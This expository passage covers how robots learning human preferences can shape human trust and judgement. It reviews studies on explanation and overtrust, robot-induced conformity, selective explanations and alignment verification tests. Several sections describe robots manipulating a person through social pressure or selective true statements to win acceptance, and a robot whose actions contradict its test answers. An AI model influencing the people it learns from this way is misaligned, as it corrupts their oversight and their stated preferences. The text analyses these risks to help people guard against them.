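A true explanation can also mislead if it states the robot's reason but not how much weight the robot gives it. Suppose L hears that the robot is protecting the laptop, concludes that the laptop is safe and leaves the room, but the robot's weight on closeness is only −1.1. The next day, a chair blocks the usual detour, and the remaining one takes 2 extra units of time. L would still take that detour, but the robot now prefers the short path past the laptop.

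*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how likely people's trust was to change after a robot failed to make a delivery. When the robot gave a long explanation, someone with high trust still had high trust afterward with a probability of 0.74, and someone with low trust regained high trust with a probability of 0.1. Short explanations preserved high trust slightly better but didn't repair lost trust.

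If these probabilities stayed the same from one failure to the next, 57% of people who began with high trust would still have it after two explained failures in a row. Whether that is too much trust depends on how often the robot fails, and explaining a failure doesn't make the next delivery more likely to succeed. In this model, people with low trust who took over the controls never regained high trust, and while steering the robot by hand they couldn't see what it can do alone.

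In *When Robots Say No* (2025), Webb, Huang and colleagues had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell about as much whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time when the robot had explained. That recovery is good if the reason was sound. But the study only compared giving an explanation with giving none, so it can't show whether a plausible but false reason would have restored trust just as well.

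Explanations don't always raise trust. In the scout game, the three groups trusted their scouts about equally. More transparency doesn't reliably prevent overtrust either. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants were more likely to follow the robot's recommendation than the human memory, and they most often explained the conflict by supposing that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. This happened whether the robot communicated with little transparency or a lot.

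But trust doesn't always make people passive. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found strong evidence that people correct a robot more when they trust it, contrary to its hypothesis. The suggested reason is that people hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but wait to correct a clumsy one until it is clearly about to fail. A robot that takes silence as approval could therefore learn the wrong lesson from people who expect little of it.

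One response to overtrust is to explain why the robot might be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), which covers AI assistance in general, not robots, calls such explanations counter-explanations and proposes giving them when a person's trust is high. It cites earlier studies in which people over-relied less on AI when given counter-explanations than when given ordinary supporting explanations. The coffee robot could have given one by stating how long a detour it would accept, and L would then have known not to leave the room.

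### Agreement that the robot produced

Robots can also change people's answers. Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* with 17 students and researchers at Ghent University. Each participant sat between two Furhat robots, humanoid heads with projected faces. Participants looked at 21 sets of images that represented human values and chose which of two keywords fitted each set better. Both robots then announced their own choices, and the participant could keep or change the answer.

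The researchers scripted one of two robots to seem aware of human values. Between rounds of the task, both robots described pictures. The "value-aware" robot linked them to human life, saying for instance that it is wonderful to have someone taking care of you, while the other commented only on visual details such as the pastel colours. Fourteen of the 17 participants identified the value-aware robot.

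| Who disagreed with the participant | Answers changed | Trials (from the reported percentages) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 0% | 0 of 87 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 2.83% | 3 of 106 |
| Only the other robot | 1.02% | 1 of 98 |
| Both robots | 22.73% | 15 of 66 |

People changed their answers significantly more often, and took longer to decide, when both robots disagreed with them than when only one did. They rated the value-aware robot, which talked about values, as more loyal than the other robot, but they didn't follow it significantly more.

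The evidence is limited. The 66 trials with two dissenting robots came from only 17 people, but the statistical test treated the trials as independent. The researchers also deliberately chose image sets that both keywords described about equally well, so it was easy to change an answer. Participants labelled pictures rather than stating their own values, and nobody checked whether they still held the new opinion afterwards. The experiment shows that robots can shift a person's judgement about a value-laden picture, but not that they can change what the person cares about.

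Even a shift in answers could mislead a robot that is learning. Suppose two kitchen robots tell L that they would carry the cup past the laptop, then ask L to choose between path A, which does that, and path B, which avoids it. If the robots change answers as often as the Furhats did, L would answer "path A" 32% of the time instead of the usual 12%. Robots that ignored their own influence would treat its effect as evidence of L's preferences. After hearing "path A", they would lower the probability they give L's actual weights from 0.50 to 0.14, when allowing for the influence would lower it only to 0.29.

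Pusceddu and colleagues point out that this kind of influence could help people as well as manipulate them. For example, a robot that disagreed might make someone stop and think before falling for a scam. The difference between help and manipulation lies mostly in how the robot brings about the change.

Suppose L, sitting low at the table, misjudges path A again. If the robot says that the cup will pass within a few centimetres and L switches to path B, the robot has legitimately helped L correct a belief about the path, which L can confirm by standing up. L's values haven't changed. If the robot instead says "Most people don't worry about laptops", L learns nothing about this cup or this laptop, and a switch to path A would be a response to social pressure.

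An explanation that is true but selective is harder to judge. A robot that mentions only the time path A would save says nothing false, but L might choose differently after also hearing about the laptop. A fair test is whether L would make the same choice after hearing what the robot left out. The robot's incentives also matter. If it scores points for each accepted proposal, it has a reason to talk L into path A, and L should be more suspicious of its advice than if its score depended only on how well the trip suits L.

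The hardest case is when the robot's question or explanation prompts L to form a new preference, because L has no earlier view to distort. The robot can't avoid some influence here, but it can describe both options with equal care, let L see how each turns out, and accept a later change of mind.

In the keyword experiment, each person's answer was recorded before the robots spoke, which made it possible to measure the robots' influence. A learning robot could use the same safeguard by asking L first and explaining its own view afterwards. It could then repeat the question on another day without giving its view. If L's answers moved towards the robot's view only on days when the robot had explained that view, the robot should learn from L's answers on the other days.

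### Naming the wrong gap

A robot that explains its uncertainty can mislead its teacher by naming the wrong feature. Merker and colleagues haven't tested this with people, because the robot named the right feature in both of their user studies. Some of their simulated robots asked about random features, but the simulated people could not object when a robot named the wrong one.

Their method, ASQ, could make such an error worse than ordinary learning would, because it mostly ignores evidence from the new trips about features the robot didn't name. Suppose the robot knows that L's weight on time is −1. L gives ten trips without thinking about the laptop and takes path B on an average of 2.7. The robot wrongly decides that L neglected the cup's tilt and asks for five more trips that focus on tilt. L keeps the cup level and, no longer rushing, also remembers the laptop and takes path B on an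 average of 4.4 of the five.

With the all-or-nothing weighting from the earlier example, the robot learns about the laptop only from the first ten trips and infers a weight of 0 on closeness, which is N's weight. A robot that pooled all 15 trips would infer a weight of about −0.9. That is still far from L's true weight of −3, but it would at least reflect that the laptop matters.

L can best guard against a misleading explanation by knowing why the robot is uncertain. Besides naming the tilt, the robot could say, "In your ten trips the cup leaned by anything from 2 to 15 degrees. Did you mean to vary it?" L might reply that the cup was never that far from level, or that the robot should be asking about the laptop. This only works if people notice the mistake, and they don't always. When Peng and colleagues' robot wrongly suggested that a feature was irrelevant, people went along with it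 in 21% of cases. An open question such as "Is there anything else I've misunderstood?" might also help, but a person who forgot the laptop while demonstrating may forget it again when answering.

### A driving test for the robot's values

L can also check a robot without relying on its explanations. *Value Alignment Verification*, by Daniel Brown, Jordan Schneider, Anca Dragan and Scott Niekum, compares this to a driving test. The examiner checks whether the driver makes the right choices in a few well-chosen situations, without needing to know everything the driver thinks.

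The definition concerns behaviour. A robot is aligned to within ε if, in every situation s,

best score possible from s − score the robot would get from s ≤ ε

Both scores use the human's reward function. Exact alignment means ε is 0, so the robot always does as well as possible by the human's standards. Its weights can differ from the human's, as long as everything it might consider best is also best for the human. Checking this takes less information than learning the weights from scratch.

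In one version of the test, the robot has to choose between pairs of paths whose right answers the examiner already knows. Each right answer limits what the robot's weights can be:

w′ · (φ(preferred path) − φ(other path)) > 0

Here w′ is the robot's list of weights, φ gives each path's feature totals, and the preferred path is the one the human would choose. The program that builds the test removes any question whose answer follows from the other answers.

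Two questions are enough for L. The first compares path A, with time 1 and closeness 1, to path C, with time 3 and closeness 0. Under L, path A scores −4 and path C scores −3, so the right answer is path C. The second compares path A to path E, a longer detour with time 5 and closeness 0. Path E scores −5, so the right answer is path A.

| Robot's weights (time, closeness) | Path A or path C? | Path A or path E? | Result |
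|---|---|---|---|
| L's (−1, −3) | C | A | Pass |
| N's (−1, 0) | A | A | Fail |
| T's (0, −2) | C | E | Fail |
| Milder (−1, −1.1) | A | A | Fail |
| Close to L's (−1, −2.5) | C | A | Pass |

Any robot that passes must penalize delay, and must penalize closeness between two and four times as heavily. T fails the second question, although no number of ordinary trips past the laptop could distinguish it from L. The last robot passes even though its weights differ slightly from L's. It would choose exactly as L does in a kitchen where avoiding the laptop always adds either at most two units of time or at least four. But if the detour added 2.75 units, L would take it and the last robot wouldn't. Passing therefore guarantees choices that match L's only on the kinds of trip the examiner had in mind.

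Brown and colleagues prove that an examiner can verify exact alignment by reading the robot's weights, by asking for its reward in enough situations, by asking how much future reward it expects, or by asking it to choose between paths. If the reward has k features, the examiner needs to ask for the reward in at most k situations. In their example of a grid with a goal, ordinary squares and dangerous water, two choices between paths are enough to test any robot.

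These proofs need strong assumptions. The human must know their own reward function, the human's and robot's reward functions must be weighted sums of the same features, and the robot must be rational, meaning it always acts to maximise its own reward. The rationality assumption connects the robot's answers to its behaviour. A model like DeepThinkVLA violates it, because its gripper often contradicts its text. Such a robot could choose path C in the examination and then carry the cup past the laptop.

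The examiner could watch the robot act instead of asking it to choose. This catches a robot whose words and movements disagree, but Brown and colleagues show that it can't verify exact alignment, because a robot that acts correctly once may act differently the next time it is in the same situation. For example, T could take the short path across an empty table because it has no preference between the paths. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing which situations to watch. On a range of simulated grids, the most accurate rule picked situations along the paths that would best teach the human's reward to a learner. This rule was nearly perfect, though a few misaligned robots can still pass such a test.

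They also prove that an examiner who can build any test environment and see everything the robot would do in it can check a rational robot with just two environments. The check holds, to within a chosen ε, across infinitely many other environments with the same situations and the same human reward, even if that reward isn't a weighted sum. This is possible only in principle, since nobody can build arbitrary kitchens or observe a robot's complete plan for each one.

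Most people can't write down their reward function, so a program first asks them for comparisons, as in active learning, and turns the answers into a test for the robot. In a driving simulation with answers from artificial people, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them used only six of the 100 comparisons the program had collected. In a small pilot with real people's answers, the test was 72% accurate. A test that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can give a useful warning, but passing it isn't enough reason to leave a robot unsupervised.

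The test can be no better than the values the person gives it. If L answers the program's questions after weeks of hearing the robot say that nobody worries about laptops, the robot may pass because its explanations changed L's answers. L should answer the questions before the robot starts explaining itself, and should set aside a few answers to test the robot in scenes it hasn't practised.
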